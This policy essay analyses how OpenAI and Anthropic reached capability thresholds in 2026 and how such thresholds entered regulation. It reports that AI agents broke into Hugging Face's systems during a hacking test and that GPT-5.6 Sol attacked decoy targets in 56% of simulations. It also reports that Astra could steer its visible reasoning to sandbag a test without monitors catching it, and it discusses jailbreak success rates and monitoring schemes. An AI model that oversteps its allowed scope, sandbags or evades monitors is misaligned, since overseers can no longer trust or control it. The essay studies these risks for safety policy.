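Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a convincing case that the company was not overlooking any threat model with substantial risk, but the policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. They point out that poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

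They want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, including dangers they have not identified, along with the chance that tests miss something and how much risk they will accept. They cite NASA as an organization that publishes such figures, but these estimates can be badly wrong. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while engineers had put it closer to 1 in 100. Koessler and colleagues warn that an AI company under commercial pressure could produce a similarly reassuring estimate.

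Still, the gap between the two shuttle estimates showed that one of them was badly wrong. Published estimates would let outsiders make similar comparisons for AI, even if the numbers were too unreliable to serve as triggers. If a company had to state how often it expects novices to attempt an attack, for example, terrorism researchers could challenge that figure without access to the model.

Cohere rejects thresholds for AI that acts or copies itself without human control, because it considers the studies of that danger immature and often lacking a clear threat model. Collman and colleagues would instead respond to the same uncertainty by assuming that the risk may be high.

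## What happened when AI thresholds were reached

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided it had reached a threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI based its decision on tests showing that an existing model, Astra, was very good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic relied on how fast it expected its future models to improve, which puts its decision in the most speculative cell of the grid in the first section.

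### Astra's test results

OpenAI grades hacking ability as High or Critical. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems, with nobody helping it.
- It can invent a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, when its user supplies only a broad goal.

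A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about. Neither condition requires damage, so a model can be Critical before anyone has used it in an attack.

On the night of August 6, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had graded none of its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, above High. It tightened its controls at once but did not reach a firm conclusion until September 1.

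Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. But it might have read about those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used much less computation. It also found and used two unreported flaws. Outside the standard tests, experts had Astra work on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

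OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the company's main published examples were one browser and one operating system.

### What OpenAI paused and released

OpenAI had stopped some work before it had any doubts about Astra. During an earlier hacking test, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately halted runs on its research computers that let an advanced model execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks.

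The August 7 announcement added restrictions specific to Astra. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of its agents for risky actions. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on August 18. The company restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28.

The new monitoring system includes a small trigger based on observed hazards. If the system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches.

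OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. Its 2023 framework had ruled out further development of any model that still counted as critical after safeguards. The current framework lets the company release a Critical model if it judges that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced hacking work, and OpenAI planned to later admit more people who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits also prevent some legitimate work on finding and repairing flaws.

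In tests with known tricks for getting around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of eight worked would be

1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 51%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other checks that might catch the attacker first. Still, the refusals alone would not be enough.

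OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes another weakness. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Astra scored high, so this doesn't cast doubt on its Critical rating, but a low score from a later model would be less reassuring.

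### A hazard already partly observed

When OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, its models were well short of this level, and the hacking threshold rested on anticipated harm. By August 2026, a few incidents had occurred. A criminal had used an AI agent in a campaign of data theft and extortion against 17 organizations, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that other models had also acted outside the enclosed environments built to test them.

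In OpenAI's harm model, Astra could do severe damage if a malicious person used it or if it took harmful actions that nobody authorized. The extortion case supports the first possibility and the Hugging Face break-in supports the second, though neither came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

One break-in shows that such an incident is possible, but not how often it would happen. To learn more, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the incident and added decoy targets that the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the simulations, while Astra did so in none. These are estimates from counted cases, but they cover only one step in the harm model, and only in simulation. Astra's result also doesn't prove that its true rate is zero. If OpenAI had run 100 simulations (an invented number), a result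 of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The threshold's own effect is hard to judge because OpenAI attributed the wider slowdown partly to the break-in. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the threshold mattered, since Astra had played no part in the break-in.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns the pace of AI progress. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, gives two ways to reach it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.

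Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to its research and the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress.

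Progress in AI multiplies from year to year, so doubling the rate means squaring the annual gain. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power for training triples and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. The combined gain is 3 × 3, or 9 times. At double the rate, a single year must contain two such years:

9 × 9 = 81 times.

The researchers themselves must speed up by much more than a factor of two. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 81/3, or 27, which is 3³ and therefore three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as usual. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally, then

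rate of discovery = √(labor × computing power),

and with no extra computing power for experiments, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labor. On this model, a doubling of overall progress requires AI to multiply researchers' labor by roughly four to nine. Cotra adds that the easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, and puts the current figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve, but people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence.

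### Just under two

Anthropic first addressed the question in detail in an August 2026 report on its models' risks. Its main findings, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), were that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's new code and that research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, the company was less confident than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

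METR saw a version with fewer omissions, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, so "less than two" was accurate but did not show how close the estimate was. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. At a normal gain of 9 times per year, that would mean a gain of about 76 times (9^1.97), compared with 81 times for a factor of two.

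METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking it had not. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

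METR also made its own measurement after spending eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would be enough under the policy, which only requires automation to explain a substantial part of the doubling. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

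Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, read the public findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of two, so careful people can disagree about the same evidence.

### The November filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public, and then amended it twice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the changes. In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened at least once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress."

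A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the company may count progress it only expects.

Expectations are allowed because much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. Researchers find a better method, use it to train a model, and compare its test scores with those of earlier models. By the time several models show a faster trend, the research that produced them is months old. If the pace of progress has doubled, from a 9-fold to an 81-fold improvement a year, and Anthropic needs six months of results to be sure, its models will improve ninefold in the meantime, which used to take a full year. Bank supervisors face a similar lag in capital ratios, but they can look at a bank's loan files without waiting. The closest equivalents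 to loan files at an AI company are the share of code that AI writes and researchers' own estimates of their speed, and nobody has a long record of how well those predict progress.

Acting on expectations saves time but makes the decision much harder to check. The filing does not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw more, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The material METR could not share included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern, particularly when the danger is AI progress going too fast.

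More access would not have resolved the question either, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it. Outsiders could eventually compare Anthropic's forecasts with what its models did, if the company recorded the forecasts and later published them.

Outsiders also have to guess at the company's motives. A developer may want to avoid declaring that it has reached a threshold that brings expensive duties. But in a share offering, it can face legal trouble for omitting an important risk, and some investors may welcome news that its research is speeding up.

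### What now follows from a threshold

Anthropic changed the consequences of meeting this threshold before it declared the threshold met. Version 3 of its policy, released on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one company stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research on leading models.

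The table compares the rules for automated research, drawing on Williams and Freund and on Anthropic's current text:

| | Before February 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | First, automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher; then dramatic acceleration | Dramatic acceleration, or replacing the whole research staff |
| A written case that the risk is acceptable | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation for the industry |
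| Security against theft by the most capable governments | A commitment | A recommendation for the industry |
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, with an escape clause if competitors lacked similar safeguards | Delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic clearly has the lead |
| Public reporting | Mainly documentation for each new model | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

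Anthropic still has duties at the threshold. It plans to start ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans to systematically test its models' behavior and have at least one independent party review its risk reports. It says it cannot commit to following the stricter recommendations by itself.

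Some of Anthropic's duties apply only if it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. For example, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if its risk report on such a model leaves out important information. The November declaration was about future models and the overall rate of progress, so it is unclear whether these duties have begun. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications."

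Williams and Freund worry most that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Pausing is a costly signal that a company takes the danger seriously, whereas a report admitting high risk may attract little notice. Some people felt misled because Anthropic had let them believe the old promise was binding. Other companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken their own. Anthropic also still sets most of its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

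Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favorably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. Under the old rules, a company that declared that it had crossed a threshold had a great deal to lose, so it had a reason to conclude that the threshold was still some way off. The existing protections against biological and chemical misuse remained in place, and the new reports cover some models that the company uses only internally.

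Later events in 2026 gave some support to each side. Anthropic declared a threshold met on uncertain evidence, as defenders of the change would expect when a declaration requires less of the company. Its August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to catch dangerous chemical and biological requests. But the November declaration came without a pause, and Zinner could find no separate public announcement of it. OpenAI had also slowed its own training by several weeks, at what it called great cost, without waiting for its competitors. This weakens Anthropic's argument about competition but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic might have needed much longer than a few weeks to meet its old requirements.

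### When observation comes soon enough

A trigger can rely on observation if people have time to measure the danger and respond before the harm occurs. OpenAI mostly had that time with malicious users, because experts could test Astra in weeks and outsiders couldn't misuse it until the company released it. Hacking incidents also range from small to very large, so people can build up a record of small ones before a very large one happens.

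OpenAI had less time to deal with unauthorized actions by the models themselves. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, so the test itself caused the harm. Developers therefore have to design secure test environments around the abilities they expect a new model to have, before they know how capable it is. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use and its most advanced training runs. After the incident, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

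For automated research, both the measurement and the response are slow. It takes several models to establish that progress has sped up, and Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's view that the highest level of security isn't yet possible. Suppose that adequate protection takes two years to build and a doubling in the pace of progress takes six months to confirm. A company that waits for confirmation before building would have the protection two and a half years after the doubling began, when its models would already have made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace.

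## Whether regulators could have written capability thresholds without safety researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic had capability thresholds to reach in 2026 because a fairly small group had worked out the idea three years earlier. Many of them had studied catastrophic AI risk long before governments took it up. Intelligence agencies and biosecurity officials also plan for attacks that have never happened, so they might have arrived at similar thresholds without this group. But regulators might instead have kept writing rules for hiring software and facial recognition.

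### The argument and three conclusions

The case for the researchers' importance rests on four premises:

1. A capability threshold needs a threat model for a kind of harm that has not yet occurred.
2. By 2023, safety researchers had produced such threat models.
3. Regulators were then writing rules around particular uses of AI and harms they already knew.
4. Nobody else would have supplied the threat models soon.

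If all four premises are true, then without safety researchers, regulators would have written capability thresholds later than they could with them. Concluding that regulators would never have written them requires changing "soon" to "ever" in the last premise. Even if that premise is false, regulators might have written different thresholds, since other authors would have had different worries and tools.

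Here, "without safety researchers" means that the researchers stayed out of policy between 2021 and 2024, while the companies and models remained as they were. Imagining that the field never existed would be less useful, because concern about safety was part of the reason people founded OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and the models of 2023 might not have existed without it.

Invented numbers show how much depends on the word "soon." Suppose that in each year after 2023 there was a 30% chance that officials would write a capability threshold unaided. The average wait would be about three years, and the chance of having none after three years would be

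0.7³ ≈ 34%.

If the yearly chance were 5%, the average wait would be 20 years, and there would be an 86% chance of having none after three years. The yearly chance would have to be close to zero to justify saying "never".

Even a short delay could have mattered. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra was Critical for hacking. With a three-year delay, the first threshold would have appeared at about the time a model crossed it.

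### Rules written around uses

Six documents, or sets of documents, cover most of the drafting history: the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the research paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks," the first company policies, British government guidance, and the commitments companies made in Seoul.

| Document | Who drafted it | What sets off a response |
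|---|---|---|
| AI Act proposal, April 2021 | Commission officials, after an expert group and a public consultation | The purpose a system is meant for |
| NIST framework, January 2023 | NIST staff, with comments from more than 240 organizations | Left to each organization |
| "Model evaluation for extreme risks," May 2023 | 21 researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits | Tests for dangerous capabilities (a proposal) |
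| First company policies, from September 2023 | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Capability thresholds |
| British guidance, October 2023 | The science and technology department | Thresholds that companies set for themselves |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments, with 16 companies | Thresholds that companies set for themselves |

The Commission's proposal supports the third premise well. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and attached strict duties to others, such as screening job applicants. Most of these duties would not have applied to a language model with no particular purpose, however capable it was. The Commission could add uses to the strict list later, but the test was close to an observed-hazard standard, because the Commission had to consider how far a use had already caused harm or raised serious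 concerns in documented reports.

The Commission had access to other views through its 52-member expert group, which included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had helped start two organizations that study catastrophic risks. His membership was not enough to produce capability thresholds. Perhaps safety researchers had no proposal that officials could use in 2021, or no existing model made the danger seem real.

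European governments soon noticed the gap for general-purpose AI. They began negotiating over it in November 2021 and agreed on a joint position on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, one of Tallinn's organizations, had campaigned for this, so it is not a clear example of officials acting alone. The position had no capability thresholds. The final law of 2024 does address severe risks from the most capable models. In its preamble, lawmakers listed weapons, hacking, loss of control and models that copy themselves, and attributed the list to international approaches.

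NIST sets standards and does not regulate. Its AI framework is voluntary and leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate, but it advises organizations to safely stop developing and deploying an AI system if catastrophic risks are present. NIST did not explain how to recognize such a risk in a model, so the framework gives a response without an indicator or a threshold. Officials could therefore write down the idea of stopping because of catastrophic risk before any company had a policy. They may have had help with this, since researchers at Berkeley had published advice in 2022 on how standards like NIST's could address such risks.

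The third premise is therefore mostly true of the officials who wrote general rules for AI, but not of those whose job was to prevent attacks. The officials writing general rules had ordinary reasons to wait for observed harm, including that forecasts are hard to defend.

### Who supplied the threat models

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" came close to a blueprint for capability thresholds. Its lead author, Toby Shevlane, worked at Google DeepMind, and his coauthors included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They proposed deciding whether to train or release a model by testing models for nine abilities, including hacking, acquiring weapons, deceiving people, developing AI, and spreading copies of themselves. They defined extreme risks partly by scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

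Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the group that later became METR, which tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. OpenAI also consulted outside weapons specialists. No law entitled regulators to the same access, so AI companies' staff and invited testers learned what a new model could do months before officials did.

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky recalls working with METR in 2023 to define if-then commitments, which they then called "responsible scaling policies," and to argue for them in public. He also privately encouraged companies to adopt them. He writes that there was little discussion of such ideas before the first policies came out in late 2023.

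He had reasons to remember it that way. He had a financial interest in two of the companies and had helped lead Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and people who help invent something tend to think of it as new. But his claims are modest. He describes the early policies as prototypes, credits the phrase "if-then commitments" to another paper, and thought in 2024 that it was too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. His account is good evidence of what he and METR did but poor evidence of what intelligence agencies were doing, since he would not have seen their classified work.

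The primer also shows how much a threat model has to specify. The attacker Karnofsky describes might have $50,000 and six months, and a "substantial" chance of success might mean more than 10%. Any regulator writing the same threshold would have needed someone to propose and defend numbers like these.

Some of this expertise came from biosecurity specialists. For its early work on biological threats, Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had assessed the risks of dangerous virus research for the US government. The second premise is therefore only partly true. Biosecurity specialists knew which steps of an attack were hard, and safety researchers asked what a general-purpose model would add to one and turned the answer into a rule for developers.

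### From company policies to government documents

Several of the researchers then moved into government or advised it. In June 2023, Britain appointed the investor Ian Hogarth, who had recently called for slowing the race to build very powerful AI, to lead a new AI taskforce. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had both coauthored the May 2023 paper. The board also included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Another coauthor, Jade Leung, left OpenAI for the taskforce and became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute that replaced it. In April 2024, the United States made Christiano head of AI safety at its own institute, part of NIST.

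Britain published its guidance on October 27, 2023, less than six weeks after Anthropic's policy. Its first recommended practice was "responsible capability scaling," a name very close to the one METR and Anthropic used. The department said it had collected ideas from research institutes, companies and civil society. In Seoul the following May, the companies promised to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors," including their home governments "as appropriate," and to explain how they chose those thresholds.

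*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) credits the Seoul commitments and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park with laying the foundation for developers to disclose risks voluntarily and adopt if-then commitments. The dates suggest a smaller role, since Anthropic's policy came out six weeks before the Bletchley summit. The summits helped spread an idea that companies and researchers already had.

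The British and Seoul documents also show a problem with the original question, because in both cases governments asked companies to write capability thresholds instead of writing them themselves. When governments did set a numerical threshold, they set it for the computing power used in training, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a proxy. Such a rule needs only a loose threat model. The first premise is therefore true of capability thresholds, but governments could adopt other rules without a detailed threat model.

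Later laws still depend on the companies' policies, which Stelling and colleagues describe as a source and point of reference for legislation. In turn, METR (2025) published a template for company policies that draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on California's 2025 law on advanced AI, along with METR's own comparison of twelve companies' existing policies.

This history shows how the thresholds came about, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise. Once companies had published thresholds, officials had little reason to invent their own, so the absence of an independent government version after 2023 is to be expected whether or not officials could have written one. Evidence for the fourth premise has to come mainly from before September 2023.

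### Agencies that already planned for new attacks

That earlier evidence gives the opposing side a strong case. Governments had employed people for decades to work out who might build a terrible weapon and what would stop them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried and failed to cause mass deaths with anthrax. In 2011 a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, published a detailed study of why the cult had succeeded with nerve gas but failed with anthrax, which was in effect a study of the steps where amateurs need help.

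Biosecurity officials had also written rules based on what research might make possible. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of experiments that deserved review, such as making a microbe more contagious or making a vaccine ineffective. A 2012 government policy applied a similar list to federally funded work on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. The policy called for a review if scientists could reasonably expect an experiment to have one of these effects, whether or not anyone had misused such research. Officials could have outlined a capability threshold by replacing "experiment" with "AI model" in this policy.

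In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, prompted a test of AI by inviting an American drug company to discuss how its technology could be misused. To prepare, the company's scientists reversed a program that normally steers drug designs away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists published the result in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released.

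Defense officials had anticipated automated hacking too. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency held a contest in which seven computer systems found and repaired software flaws without human help. In January 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export some software for training AI to recognize objects in satellite images, a rule based on what the software could do.

On this view, officials needed only a reason to apply these habits to chatbots, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave them one. Within months of GPT-4's release, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt asked students without scientific training to question chatbots about pandemics, and within an hour the chatbots had named four viruses that could cause one. Journalists would have reported such a result, and legislators would have asked weapons experts about it.

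The defense side can answer that none of these public examples involves the threat model behind the 2023 thresholds, in which a general-purpose product could coach millions of people who lack scientific training. The drug-design program needed an expert to run it and interpret the results, and the research policy covered trained scientists in funded laboratories. Officials had most of the parts of a rule for general-purpose models, but no public document from before 2023 shows them putting those parts together, though classified documents might.

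Export controls on hacking tools suggest how a security agency might have written AI capability thresholds. In 2013, about 40 countries agreed to control exports of "intrusion software," which they defined by its ability to get past a computer's defenses. Security researchers objected that the wording could require a license for the routine exchange of information they needed to fix flaws. After these objections, the United States withdrew its proposed rule, and the countries narrowed the control in 2017. Officials were able to write a capability rule, but it was a poor one until specialists became involved. A national-security rule for AI might likewise have relied on licenses and secrecy, and the public might have learned little about its thresholds.

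The two groups of experts also overlap, so removing safety researchers from the story would also remove some of the people who might have replaced them. Jason Matheny published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, then later ran the US intelligence community's research agency and worked in the White House. In 2022 he took over RAND, a research institute with close ties to the military. RAND later wrote the security guidelines that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use in their policies, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had also helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The national-security route was less independent than it looks if Matheny counts as a safety researcher, and if he counts as an official, at least one official already knew the relevant ideas.

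### The framework of November 2026

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy document that circulated in Washington that November, seems to be a direct example of the other route. It proposes that the government sort AI models into hazard levels, each with required safeguards, modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels within six months. Federal examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

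The document presents this as the product of "decades of national security expertise" and mentions no AI safety research. It names no author and cites no sources. Its appeals to courage and the American people suggest that a politician's office or an advocacy group wrote it, but that is a guess.

The proposal's possible borrowings from earlier AI work are easier to identify, though none is proven. Its title matches the EU Code of Practice's term for a company's safety policy. Anthropic had already modeled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels in 2023. The proposed scale covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Safety researchers had been writing for years about loss of control, which has no counterpart in the nuclear categories or the biosafety levels.

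Regulators who borrow the nuclear scale's format also have to work out where to set the thresholds. The Department of Energy's 1992 standard put a building with at least 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 in the lowest of three hazard categories, and one with 900 grams in the middle category. Engineers had calculated these amounts from the radiation dose a person nearby could receive in an accident. When the department later adopted newer dose estimates, the first figure rose to 38.6 grams. Nobody has an equivalent calculation that turns an AI model's test score into an expected number of deaths. The framework leaves that task to the agencies, so it proposes thresholds without supplying the threat models.

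A document from 2026 would be weak evidence about what regulators could have written in 2023, even if a security official with no knowledge of AI safety research had written every word. By 2026, company policies had been public for three years, AI agents had broken into real systems, and safety groups had been lobbying Congress. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government instead of by AI companies. In October, the White House's AI task force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Anyone writing a framework that autumn could have picked up the idea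 from many places.

Bayes' rule gives a sense of how little the document should change anyone's mind. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that security agencies could have written such thresholds unaided by 2023. A document like this would probably have appeared in 2026 in either case, say with a probability of 90% if the agencies had been able to and 80% if they had not. Seeing it raises the 50% only to

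0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Suppose instead that someone found a 2022 threat assessment in an archive, in which an intelligence agency described a general-purpose AI coaching a novice. Suppose also that the chance of finding one is 40% if the agencies were capable and 5% if they were not. The same calculation then puts the probability that they were capable at 0.4 / 0.45, or about 89%.

Chinese policy is not a fully independent test either. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* describes a 2025 framework from China's standards committee that lists losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a safety risk, and ranks AI for designing pathogens near the top of a five-tier scale. By then, China had signed the Bletchley declaration, and Chinese and Western scientists had met in Beijing in 2024 to discuss limits on dangerous AI.

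### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

Whether regulators could have written capability thresholds without safety researchers depends on the danger. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine abilities. Government had obvious experts on two of them, hacking and acquiring weapons. Two more, persuasion and political strategy, are close to what intelligence services study when they track foreign influence campaigns. No agency had the job of studying the other five: deception by an AI model, long-term planning, awareness of being tested, AI development and self-copying.

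Officials would have needed the least help writing thresholds for hacking. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, published an assessment of how much AI would help attackers over the next two years. It rated the benefit separately for leading states, capable groups such as organized criminals, and less skilled hackers. The assessment contained most of a threat model, and it came out only four months after Anthropic's first policy. The agency had surely heard from the AI taskforce by then, but it had the expertise to judge the question itself.

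Officials had an advantage over private researchers on nuclear weapons because the relevant facts are secret. In October 2023, Biden ordered the Department of Energy to develop tests for nuclear, chemical and biological threats from AI, and Anthropic later worked with the department's nuclear security agency to test its own models. Expertise on biological weapons, however, was spread among agencies, contractors and universities.

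American senators took up the same dangers in April 2024, when a bipartisan group proposed federal oversight of advanced models to reduce the risk of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks, according to Senator Reed's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Loss of control was not among the four threats. The proposal covered only models that did not yet exist, so it rested on anticipated harm. The resulting bill would have created an office with a national-security mission and directed it to work with companies against misuse by foreign adversaries, according to Senator Hassan's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The senators were writing after the first company policies, so this does not show that they would have acted alone, but it suggests which dangers people with a national-security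 outlook take up first.

Governments had considered loss of control earlier and reached different conclusions. A White House report in October 2016 discussed the fear of superintelligent AI and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. Britain's national AI strategy of September 2021 said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. Neither document led to a threshold. "Non-aligned" is the researchers' term, and British groups that study extreme risks had been advising officials for years, so the American report is better evidence of what officials thought when they knew the threat model and were not persuaded by it.

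The threat model for automated research also came almost entirely from outside government. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine that could design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion," and safety researchers developed the idea over the following decades. Economists studied part of it too. In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether computing was about to cause runaway economic growth, and found that most of them indicated it was not. Regulators who relied on economists might have watched productivity statistics, which would show a change much later than a company's own research results.

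Recent proposals suggest that officials working alone might have moved slowly on loss of control and self-improving AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that metrics for these two dangers did not exist in June 2026, nearly three years after the first company policy, even though safety researchers had worked on the problem throughout. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a bill in Congress gained a separate category of catastrophic risk for self-improving AI only that November. Companies also treat the two dangers separately from misuse. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one section on misuse, which covers weapons, hacking and manipulation, and another on automated research and misalignment.

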